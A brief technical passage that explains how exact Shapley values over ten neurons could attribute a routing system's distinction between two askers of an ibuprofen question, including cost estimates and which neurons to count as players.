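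Ten neurons form only 1,024 coalitions, so their Shapley values don't need a gradient approximation. DFAMS takes 0.13 seconds to route a query. If each coalition took that long to run, calculating the values exactly would take a little over two minutes per query. If someone found a community that distinguishes the student's ibuprofen question from the doctor's, these values would show how much each of its neurons contributes to that distinction. The always-on neurons should be players too, because holding them fixed would hide any credit they share with the other six.
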